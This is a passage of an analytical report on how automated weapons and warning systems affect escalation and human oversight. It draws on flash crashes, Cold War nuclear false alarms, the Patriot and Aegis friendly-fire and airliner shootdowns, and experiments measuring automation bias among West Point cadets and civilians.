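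Keeping a person in the loop on only one side gives limited protection against escalation. If one side replies in a second, then holds fire while a person on the other side takes 30 seconds to respond, the two sides exchange only about four replies in a minute. If each reply is 1.2 times as forceful as the last (k = 1.2), force only doubles in that time. But the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania warns that a person may only delay the escalation unless every side has some way to halt it. The delay does lasting good only if the person uses it to choose a milder reply. A commander who is losing equipment while waiting for approvals will also be under pressure to remove the approval step.

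### The flash crash and the idea of a flash war

A real spiral with a known gain occurred on Amazon in 2011, when two sellers used programs to set their prices for a biology textbook. Once a day, one program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, and a few hours later the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first. The combined gain was about 1.27, so both prices rose by roughly 27% a day. They peaked at $23,698,655.93 before somebody noticed. At that rate, a $135 book takes about 51 days to reach the peak. The programs were slow by military standards, but prices still spiralled because the gain was well above 1 and nobody was watching.

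A much faster spiral hit the American stock market on 6 May 2010. An algorithm was selling 75,000 E-minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index, for the investment firm Waddell & Reed. High-frequency traders bought them and tried to resell them to one another. In one 14-second period, their programs traded 27,000 contracts. As trading volume rose, the selling algorithm offered more contracts, which the market could not absorb. The fall in prices spread to other markets, where some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

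At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in E-minis for five seconds. Prices then recovered quickly. The exchanges later cancelled tens of thousands of trades, and regulators added more *circuit breakers*, rules that halt trading when prices move too far. A 2012 rule stops trading in a share for five minutes if its price stays outside a set band for more than 15 seconds. On one day in August 2015, these breakers tripped over 1,200 times.

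Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official, asks in *Army of None* whether a similar chain of reactions could cause a "flash war". As in the stock market, rival programs would react to each other at *machine speed*, too fast for a person to assess each step, in conditions that no designer had fully anticipated. Deliberate deception is a risk in both settings. In 2016 a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, pleaded guilty to fraud after using automated orders to create a false impression of demand, including on the day of the crash. Scharre thinks blaming Sarao for the crash is too simple, but an enemy would have far stronger reasons than a trader to feed false signals to a machine.

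The comparison fails in several ways. An exchange has the authority to stop everyone trading on it at once, but Altmann and Sauer observe that international politics has no such authority. Bradford Tousley, an official at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, told Scharre that "there's no 'time out' in the military". A state that paused alone would expose itself to attack, which is what Schelling's governments fear. Deaths also can't be reversed the way an exchange can cancel a trade. And rival armies seldom get to watch their automated systems fight, so they have less to learn from than regulators, who see circuit breakers trip every day.

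Tousley was not worried about a flash war, because weapons take time to reach their targets. If a missile takes 20 minutes to fly 700 miles, leaders can telephone each other before it lands. He made an exception for electronic warfare and computer networks, where a bad event can unfold in milliseconds.

The objection that missiles take time to arrive is strong for long-range weapons but weaker for forces already within reach of each other. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a fast anti-ship missile, and two drone swarms over the same strait might have less. Flight time also helps a government only if it can call off the missile or persuade the other side to wait and see where it lands. A flash war between nearby forces is easier to imagine than a war between continents that begins and ends in a minute. The more plausible danger is a very fast clash after which leaders must decide,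 more slowly, how to respond to a burning ship without clear evidence of who started the fighting.

### Less time to verify a warning

Automated weapons could put pressure on nuclear decisions even if nobody automated those decisions. In Horowitz's account, armed forces adopt AI to act faster than their opponents, and conventional war speeds up. A government then fears that it could lose the war, or its leaders, too quickly to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. To protect itself, it may adopt *launch on warning* (firing before the enemy's warheads land) or *pre-delegation* (giving junior commanders advance permission to fire). Either policy leaves fewer people with less time to discover that a warning is false.

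Such policies would remove safeguards like the ten-minute check in the example above. Altmann and Sauer note that during the Cold War, people used the flight time of missiles and bombers to recognise false alarms. They expect the pursuit of speed to eliminate such double-checking in conventional forces too.

Horowitz also expects time pressure to push leaders towards quick, intuitive judgments and away from slower, deliberate reasoning, a distinction drawn from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Hypersonic missiles and other fast weapons leave leaders less time to decide too, but Horowitz thinks AI is different because people are also tempted to hand the judgment over to it.

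How serious this is depends on whether people trust the machine more than its performance warrants. Horowitz describes three periods in the life of a new technology. At first, staff can be so enthusiastic about the machine that they miss its errors. After accidents and disappointments, they may trust it too little, even once it has improved. With experience, their trust comes to match its performance. Horowitz considers the period of excessive trust the most dangerous, but distrust is also dangerous, since officers might ignore a reliable system that had correctly identified a false alarm. The theory does not predict when a particular armed force will pass from one period to the next.

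The start of this chain is also open to doubt. Horowitz notes that nuclear powers have long planned for a conventional war to go badly and quickly, so a faster defeat would not necessarily catch them unprepared. Such planning is less reassuring where conventional and nuclear forces share radars or communications, because an attack on one would damage the other.

### Delegation that nobody can recall

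Speed and loss of control are separate dangers, because even a slow weapon can be impossible to stop. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of a talk on autonomous weapons, treats them as two characteristics, each with its own effects on deterrence.

Before a crisis, a government decides under what conditions its forces may act and writes those conditions into orders or software. During the crisis, an event meets the conditions even though nobody had it in mind when writing them, and the forces act. When the government finds out, it wants to stop them, but jamming has cut the radio link, the weapon has already been launched, or the people with authority to cancel the order are dead.

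The Soviet Union's Perimeter system took delegation unusually far. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. In most accounts, it would contact the General Staff if it detected a nuclear attack. If nobody replied, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to strike the United States. The danger is that such a system could detect an attack by mistake and get no reply because of a broken cable.

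Yet a system like Perimeter could also make leaders more patient. If they are sure that retaliation will follow even if they are killed, they do not have to launch on an uncertain warning. Whether the system makes war more likely therefore depends on whether the risk of a false trigger is greater than the risk of a hasty decision by frightened leaders, and nobody outside the Soviet command could measure either risk.

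*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) imagines a much larger version, in which millions of drones guard disputed borders. During negotiations, leaders show toughness by tightening their defence policies and writing them into the drones' software. One boundary violation triggers an automatic response that crosses a deeper boundary, and the exchange grows into a global war that kills almost everyone. This ending is far-fetched because it requires every government to leave itself no working override. It is more believable that leaders would write such policies into software, because a threat is more convincing if the government making it seems unable to back down.

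Schelling described a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a government may frighten an opponent by entering a situation that it does not fully control. Software that nobody can recall would make such a threat very credible, provided the opponent knew about it. Horowitz replies that leaders generally dislike limiting their own options and want to control any use of nuclear weapons, so they have a strong motive to keep the ability to stop such systems. One exception is Russia's Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo that could in theory wait for years near an enemy's coast, though how close it is to deployment is disputed.

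Governments can lose control by accident. In 2017 operators lost contact with a US Army Shadow drone, which flew more than 600 miles before crashing in a Colorado forest. It harmed nobody, but an armed drone that strayed over a disputed border during a crisis could start the exchange of fire that Roff describes.

### Signals of restraint

Governments in a crisis also use actions and restraint to signal that they want to stop escalating. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, argue that this kind of bargaining often requires leaders to see the situation as their opponents do, or to slow events down until tempers cool. They suggest that a machine's speed and lack of emotion, which advocates count as strengths, could therefore be weaknesses. They are writing about language models that advise officials, and they think simple instructions can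 make such models less aggressive, but their concern about speed and lack of emotion applies at least as well to automated weapons.

Software trained to detect attacks can miss signs of restraint, because it will have learned from examples of missile launches and hostile manoeuvres. If an opposing warship switches off its targeting radar or an aircraft turns away a little early, an experienced captain may see restraint, but the software may register only the absence of a threat. If weapons on the captain's ship are already responding to an earlier move, that absence may not be enough to stop them.

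Machines may also treat an act as deliberate when the enemy government never intended it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) relays the argument that in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an AI that assumed every state was a rational actor might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's approval. President Kennedy's advisers had planned to answer such an attack with an air strike, and a program following that plan would have launched one, but Kennedy held back.

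Autonomous weapons also make signalling difficult, because an opponent cannot tell whether a weapon's behaviour was intended. When an officer has a clear shot and does not take it, the other side learns something about that officer's orders or intentions. If an autonomous weapon holds fire, the government may have chosen restraint, the software may have failed to recognise the target, or the weapon may have jammed. An attack could likewise be a decision or a fault.

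That uncertainty can also help end a crisis. A government that wants peace can say its drone malfunctioned, and one that has lost a drone has no dead crew to avenge. Israel, Syria, Turkey and Pakistan have all shot down drones without a wider war. Scharre suggests this was partly because nobody seriously disputed whose airspace the drones had entered. Where two states claim the same territory, each has more reason to treat the loss of a drone as a challenge, and the low cost of drones may encourage both to send more there.

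### How automation could make waiting safer

Automation can also give people more time to decide, although several of these mechanisms assume that it takes time away. Horowitz argues that software which recognises a missile launch sooner could give decision-makers more time to deliberate. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, staff need 12 minutes to confirm the warning, and an order takes 5 minutes to carry out. Leaders then have 13 minutes to decide. If software reduces the confirmation to 4 minutes without adding errors, they have 21. They keep this gain only if they use the extra minutes to deliberate. In a conventional battle, a commander may instead use them to strike sooner, and the enemy may then do the same.

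A more fundamental argument is that the temptation to strike first depends on what each side has to lose by waiting. Schelling reasoned that if both sides had forces that could survive an attack and strike back, neither would be strongly tempted to strike first. In the formula, secure forces reduce S, the loss from being struck first. If automated defences around missile bases cut S from 100 to 50 while F stays at 40, the threshold for striking rises from 40% to 80%, so the 50% estimate would no longer start a war. If S falls to 40 or less, no warning justifies a first strike.

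The effect depends on what the defences protect. A shield over a country's cities would also reduce the damage from the enemy's retaliation, and so reduce F. If F fell from 40 to 20 while S fell from 100 to 50, the threshold would be back at 40%. The enemy would see that its power to retaliate had shrunk, and would have more to fear from waiting. Schelling therefore thought that protecting retaliatory weapons mattered more for stability than protecting people, and that weapons able to destroy the other side's forces were the most dangerous. He also warned that some improvements in warning systems could backfire by leading a side to accept more false alarms.

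Uncrewed weapons have two opposing effects on the incentive to strike first. Their owner can more safely hold fire, as Arkin argued of robots, but also has less to lose by starting a fight. Altmann and Sauer expect the second effect to be stronger, because swarms would be cheap, would spare the attacker's soldiers and would be hard to defend against. That gives an advantage to whoever attacks first. The first effect could be stronger for a state that used drones mainly to replace exposed forces it would otherwise have had to use quickly or lose.

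AI could also undermine secure forces by finding them. Drones and software that combines data from many sensors might track mobile missile launchers on land, and networks of sensors might detect submarines in narrow passages. James Johnson's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that AI is unlikely to transform strategy on its own but will strengthen the destabilising effects of existing advanced weapons. Horowitz doubts that these searches would succeed soon. An attacker would have to follow every launcher across a large country at once and hit them all before they moved, while the defender tried to hide them. Tracking submarines would need a vast number of sensors and better batteries. But a government may act on its fear of losing these forces even if its opponent could not destroy them.

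Some scholars doubt that war will reach machine speed. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Jon Lindsay jokes that it is "just 10 years away, and it always will be". US forces struck a target in Iran about every three minutes on average, which suggests that AI can raise the tempo of a campaign. That is still far slower than the one-second replies in the example, and it involved one side planning attacks, not two automated forces reacting to each other.

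Theory can show which conditions would make automation dangerous, but not how often they occur. Horowitz thinks the evidence is too thin for even a weak empirical claim about nuclear stability, and *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) calls it "genuinely open" whether faster development of military AI makes war between great powers more likely. Horowitz predicts that governments will take fewer risks with AI the more confident they are that their nuclear forces would survive a first strike. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, which may see their forces as vulnerable, would be more tempted to automate. S is also largest compared with F for these governments, so a false warning would have to raise their estimate of the chance of attack by less than other governments' before striking first seemed safer.

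## What past false alarms and misidentifications show

Warning systems have falsely reported nuclear attacks, and air-defence crews have shot down airliners and allied jets that they mistook for enemy aircraft. In some of these cases, inquiries and declassified documents show what the machines displayed, what the people in charge knew and how long they had to decide.

### False warnings of nuclear attack

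On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, showed a mass launch of Soviet missiles. The same warning appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD launched ten fighters. The plane from which a president would direct a nuclear war took off without the president, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). These aircraft could turn back, so officers could prepare for an attack while they checked whether it was real.

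The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reports that after about six minutes satellite data had not confirmed any launch, and leaders decided against retaliation. The group's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that the radar sites also detected nothing, and that low tension with Moscow made officers sceptical from the start. The check may have gone less smoothly than this account suggests. In a headline for a set of documents, the National Security Archive states that NORAD concluded an attack was under way eight minutes after 1,400 missiles appeared on its screens. If that is right, some of the people responsible for catching the error believed it at first.

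In most accounts, a technician caused the false alarm by loading a training tape into the wrong computer. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, describes the fault more loosely, as test data that entered the live warning computers by accident. The National Security Archive calls the tape story a distortion. It says that software simulating an attack for a test somehow reached the live display, and that NORAD's commander later admitted nobody could reproduce the failure. NORAD moved its testing to a separate site, which cost $16 million.

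The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". After more false alarms the following year, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and respond with one of their own, much like the spirals theorists describe. An official could only hope that the Soviet Union had equally good safeguards.

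The alarm of 3 June 1980 is better documented. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes how Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles coming from submarines, then more 18 seconds later. The duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines. A faulty chip at NORAD was writing the digit 2 at random into messages that should have reported zero missiles. Within minutes, officers at every command post had concluded that the data were wrong. The satellites and some radars, which also sent them data directly, showed no launch. The numbers followed no plausible plan of attack and differed between command posts.

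During one of these alarms, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard by telephone that 2,200 missiles were on their way. He was reportedly a minute from calling the president when he learned in another call that other warning systems showed no launch. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places this in November 1979, while Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, places it on 3 June 1980. The story is second-hand, from the memoirs of Brzezinski's former aide Robert Gates.

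The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had less evidence to check his warning against. One night in September 1983, the Oko satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov had about ten minutes to decide, according to Russia Matters, and told his superiors that the alarm was false. Physics Today reports that he did so because he thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. The radar was weak evidence at first, because it could not have detected the missiles until minutes later. Investigators eventually blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

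Petrov was unusually well placed to doubt Oko's warning because he spent most of his working time refining its software. Another duty officer might have passed the warning on. His main argument was also risky, because Soviet leaders feared a small, sudden strike aimed at them. Nobody knows what they would have done if he had reported an attack, and much of the story rests on interviews he gave later.

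### Two Patriot shootdowns in Iraq

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. A person must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it.

Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. Engineers had based the computer's criteria on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit the descending Tornado. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq had.

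Several other safeguards failed at the same time. Allied aircraft carry an identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder, which answers a coded radio query. The Tornado's crew did not know that their transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power. The battery lacked the codes for a simpler backup query. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The battery's crew saw a symbol for a missile heading straight at them and had about a minute to decide. They fired and killed both airmen.

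The crew had followed the rules of engagement and their training, which taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence. The British inquiry believed that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have changed the jet's classification as its path changed. But waiting could have killed the crew if a real missile had been approaching.

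Commanders then tried to put a person back into the decision. They left Patriot in automatic mode but ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, explains how this safeguard failed. In early April, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare, but the first available launcher fired automatically. There was no ballistic missile to hit. The interceptor's seeker instead detected a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor struck it, killing the pilot, Lt. Nathan White.

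An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command eventually took no disciplinary action, according to a December 2004 news report in the AI Incident Database.

Patriot's crews had good reason to trust it. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, found that Patriot had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same airspace. The panel judged that a largely automatic system suited a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to these conditions, and it called for more operator control.

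More human control also had a drawback. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to get that permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

### Two airliners

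The cruiser USS Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft by radar, helps sailors identify them and guides the ship's missiles. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that fighter jets also used. The crew had 3 minutes and 45 seconds to deal with the aircraft while colleagues in the same command centre fought the gunboats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. The crew mistook the airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

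Aegis had detected the airliner's civilian transponder soon after take-off. It had also detected a military signal, most likely from an F-14 fighter on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that an operator mistakenly attached the military signal to the airliner. The officer coordinating air defence accepted the match because Iranian military aircraft could send both kinds of signal.

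Crew members also reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, though the ship's data showed it climbing. Their displays did not show the rate of climb, so they had to compare successive altitude readings during a gun battle. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first repeated the crew's mistakes in public, announcing that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its usual air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry found the aircraft was climbing at 400 to 475 miles per hour and had stayed inside the corridor.

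In his endorsement of the inquiry, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Crowe called the shootdown a "tragic and regrettable accident" with several contributing factors. He also doubted that correct readings would have saved the airliner. Without the military signal, he argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the crew would still have treated it as "unidentified, assumed hostile". The false report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before the captain fired, when he already had permission to fire. Crowe had an interest in defending his service, but his point limits what one can claim for Aegis, whose data were right but did not prove that the aircraft was an airliner. David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, later wrote that he had judged the same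 aircraft not to be a threat.

The Vincennes's captain also knew the danger of holding fire. In 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Stark's Phalanx gun, which might have shot the missiles down, had been on standby.

Iran was also expecting an attack when a Revolutionary Guards air-defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 on 8 January 2020. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at US forces in Iraq, and it feared retaliation. The crew shot the airliner down minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran's accident investigators reported that the crew had moved its missile unit and failed to realign its radar. The resulting 107-degree error made the airliner seem to approach from a different direction. The operator tried to report the target, but the message did not get through,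 and he fired without the required approval.

A Revolutionary Guards commander said the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. That explanation does not explain well why he fired a second missile about half a minute after the first. A Canadian forensic team concluded in 2021 that he had probably acted without orders, but it held senior Iranian officials responsible for the conditions that led to the shootdown, including their failure to close the airspace.

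### Neither people nor machines were consistently right

| Case | Machine | People | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | Wrong: displayed a simulated attack as real | Right: checked other sensors | No retaliation |
| Petrov, 1983 | Wrong: reported five missiles | Right: judged the alarm false | No retaliation |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Wrong: classified a jet as a missile | Wrong: accepted the classification | 2 dead |
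| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Wrong: tracked a missile that did not exist | Wrong: gave an order that caused a launch | 1 dead |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Right: showed an aircraft climbing with a civilian signal | Wrong: took it for a descending fighter | 290 dead |
| PS752, 2020 | Partly wrong: showed a real aircraft in the wrong direction | Wrong: misaligned the radar and fired without approval | 176 dead |

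In the Patriot shootdowns, people and machines made the error together. In the case of PS752, the crew set up the radar incorrectly, and the operator believed the false reading that resulted. These cases don't fit the view that people catch a machine's errors, which the two nuclear alarms support, or the view that people are less reliable than machines, which the Vincennes shootdown supports.

Time explains some of the difference. Petrov had about ten minutes, while the Patriot crew that attacked the Tornado had one minute. But the Vincennes crew had almost four minutes and accurate data, so more time alone might not have been enough. The officers at NORAD and Strategic Air Command could also check independent sensors and take reversible steps. The Patriot crew had one radar and poor communications, and could only fire or hold fire. They also believed the missile was coming for them, which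 made waiting much harder than it was for an officer in a bunker.

Whether a person was in or on the loop explains much less. Judging by the British account, the operators who shot down the Tornado chose to fire, which would put them in the loop. In the F/A-18 case, the system fired by itself under human supervision, so its operators were on the loop. The two failures happened within two weeks of each other. The operators who shot down the two airliners and the officers who rejected the nuclear alarms were all in the loop.

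### How the Army and the Navy used similar machines

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. Both systems can leave identification to people or do it automatically, and can either recommend a shot or fire without approval while a person supervises. But the two services taught their crews to use them differently.

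Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics found that training relied on rote drills at the expense of judgment. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment may be faulty and advises sailors to get other units to check a contact. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army's choices biased crews towards trusting the machine and the Navy's towards human judgment, and that neither approach prevented disaster.

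The comparison has some weaknesses. The manual dates from three years after the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, so it can't show what that crew had learned. It also tells sailors to assume a contact is hostile if time is short and the contact doesn't send the correct IFF reply. A Navy crew following that advice might have shot down the Tornado too. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified Flight 655 as civilian, but the evidence shows only that it detected a civilian signal.

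Aegis and Patriot also differ more than the comparison implies. Aegis crews can switch on automatic functions separately, for example to query aircraft in one area or remove false tracks caused by weather. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as nearly all or nothing, with few points where an operator can influence it. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among aircraft, but its engagement logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where anything friendly was unlikely to be in the way.

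Patriot's history is stronger evidence that doctrine matters. When the Army first fielded the system in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. The Army used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and its apparent success led the Army to rely on it and to reduce the experience and training of crews. Hawley had warned of the danger in a 1992 paper. By his own account, a member of the team that investigated the 2003 shootdowns told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. The threat had also changed to include ballistic missiles, which leave too little time for a person to control each step. But the automatic mode had existed from the start, and the shootdowns came after the Army changed how crews used it.

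Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever its official mode. Training and doctrine may therefore matter more than whether the human is labelled "in the loop" or "on the loop", because they determine whether the person who approves or supervises a shot can recognise a mistake. A crew can use its authority if it has practised on false tracks, knows the system's weak points and has permission to wait. The Army added cases like those of 2003 to its training and encouraged crews to question the system's classifications.

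Even good training may not prepare crews well enough. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* reported that the Vincennes crew had trained on Aegis for a year, including in simulated combat, but had never faced the pressure of real combat. Hawley now doubts that training can make people reliable supervisors of a system that is almost always right. An Army general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley still accepts that crews need automatic fire when many missiles arrive at once.

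The Navy's approach failed again on 22 December 2024, a month after Kahn and colleagues published their comparison. The cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also carries Aegis, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Both crew members of the downed jet ejected and survived. According to the Navy's inquiry, described in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's IFF equipment and data link were unreliable, and sailors on duty did not know that the IFF was failing. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group whose aircraft it was protecting. The inquiry blamed the captain's decision to fire, as well as poor training and faulty equipment.

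### What the cases leave out

Records of alarms that staff handled well are scarce, but Hart and Goldwater give a partial count. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, American warning staff held 147 conferences to assess detections of possible threats to North America. Only four alarms in that period led to a higher-level conference. The causes were a decaying rocket body, the 1979 test data, a real Soviet training launch and the faulty chip. None led to the final conference, which would have brought in the president.

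This is evidence that people regularly rejected false warnings, but it does not show how well they would have recognised a real one. No attack came, so staff who dismissed every alarm without looking would have had the same record. The senators asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack if erroneous data had come first. Patriot's nine engagements with real missiles are more useful evidence because the system's successes can be compared with its two shootdowns of allied aircraft, but they do not show how often a crew correctly overruled it.

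Secrecy also distorts the sample of known incidents. The public did not learn of a false alarm on 28 May 1980 until the National Security Archive published documents about it in 2012. Hart and Goldwater gave one line to the rocket-body alarm of 3 October 1979, and more than 40 years passed before the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) described how Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, had wondered what to do with the four or five minutes that seemed to remain. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified. Other nuclear powers have disclosed even less, so nobody can calculate how often people catch such errors or compare one country's staff with another's.

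These few cases cannot show the separate effects of time, training, fear and equipment, because all four varied together. Experiments on automation bias can isolate some of these factors. The British inquiry could fault Patriot's criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile because engineers had written them. Investigators would have had no such list to examine if a neural network had classified the target.

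## Experiments on how people use machine advice about targets

To measure automation bias, researchers must know when a machine's advice is wrong, and in an experiment they can choose when it is. They can also tell some participants that the same advice came from a person. This lets them test for *algorithm aversion*, the rejection of a machine's advice because it comes from a machine, even when the advice is right. Few researchers had run such experiments with military tasks before the 2020s, and even fewer had used military personnel as participants.

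### Knowledge of AI and reliance on it

In the largest of these experiments, members of the public tried to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Russia and China. Participants learned to recognise an aircraft by features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They practised on five images and found out after each one whether they were right. Then they had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten more images, in which some features were partly or wholly hidden.

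After most answers, a supposed team member offered an opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its opinion was right. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

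Participants changed their answers 23% of the time after receiving advice. To see who relied on the AI most, Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, using a short quiz and questions about familiarity and experience. Their model predicts that people with the lowest scores would change their answer 20% of the time after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with middle scores and 16% for those with the highest. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

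The rise in reliance is better supported than the fall, because few participants scored high. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. The fitted equation gives 16% only at a perfect score of 1, but nobody scored above about 0.9, where it gives roughly 19%. The riskiest level of knowledge is also unclear, because reliance peaks at a score of about 0.2 in the raw averages but near 0.4 in the equation.

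Skill at the task mattered about as much as knowledge of AI. People who got every practice image wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got every image right. Harder images raised the rate by 3.5 percentage points, while describing the AI as extensively tested raised it by only 1.7 points. Participants changed their answers most often for a well-tested human analyst, but they followed the AI more often than the human when the adviser was still in testing.

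These figures from Horowitz and Kahn measure how much participants relied on advice, not how often they made mistakes, and that reliance may or may not have been excessive. Participants classified an average of 53% of the practice images correctly, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. About half of that advice was wrong, however the researchers had described the adviser, but participants couldn't have known this. One result does concern mistakes: among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a wrong answer rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. Knowledge of AI may help people choose which advice to take as well as how much of it.

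### West Point cadets and similar civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the task with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in May 2025, and 236 took part for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured mistakes using only the five easier images, on which a careful viewer could check the AI's answer.

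| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice images classified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all counted trials | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of trials with wrong advice (regression estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Recorded as rejecting right AI advice, as a share of all counted trials | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

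The two pairs of rates for following wrong advice differ because they have different denominators. The lower pair includes trials in which the AI was right, so nobody could follow wrong advice. The AI was wrong in about half the trials, so leaving out the others roughly doubles the rates. The regression covers 870 trials, all with wrong advice, and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. With the margin of error, its estimates range from 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and from 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians.

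The higher pair of figures better indicates how often someone would accept a bad recommendation. Even these figures may be too low, because some participants had already chosen the wrong answer before the AI recommended it, so the recommendation could not have changed a right answer to a wrong one.

Kahn and colleagues also conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. They recorded about 45% of trials as rejections of correct advice, which is probably much too high. About half of the cadets' 516 trials would have had correct advice, so 229 rejections would mean that cadets refused it nearly nine times in ten. Yet they had classified 77% of the practice images correctly without help. In most of these "rejections", the cadet probably answered correctly, the AI agreed and the cadet had no reason to change the answer.

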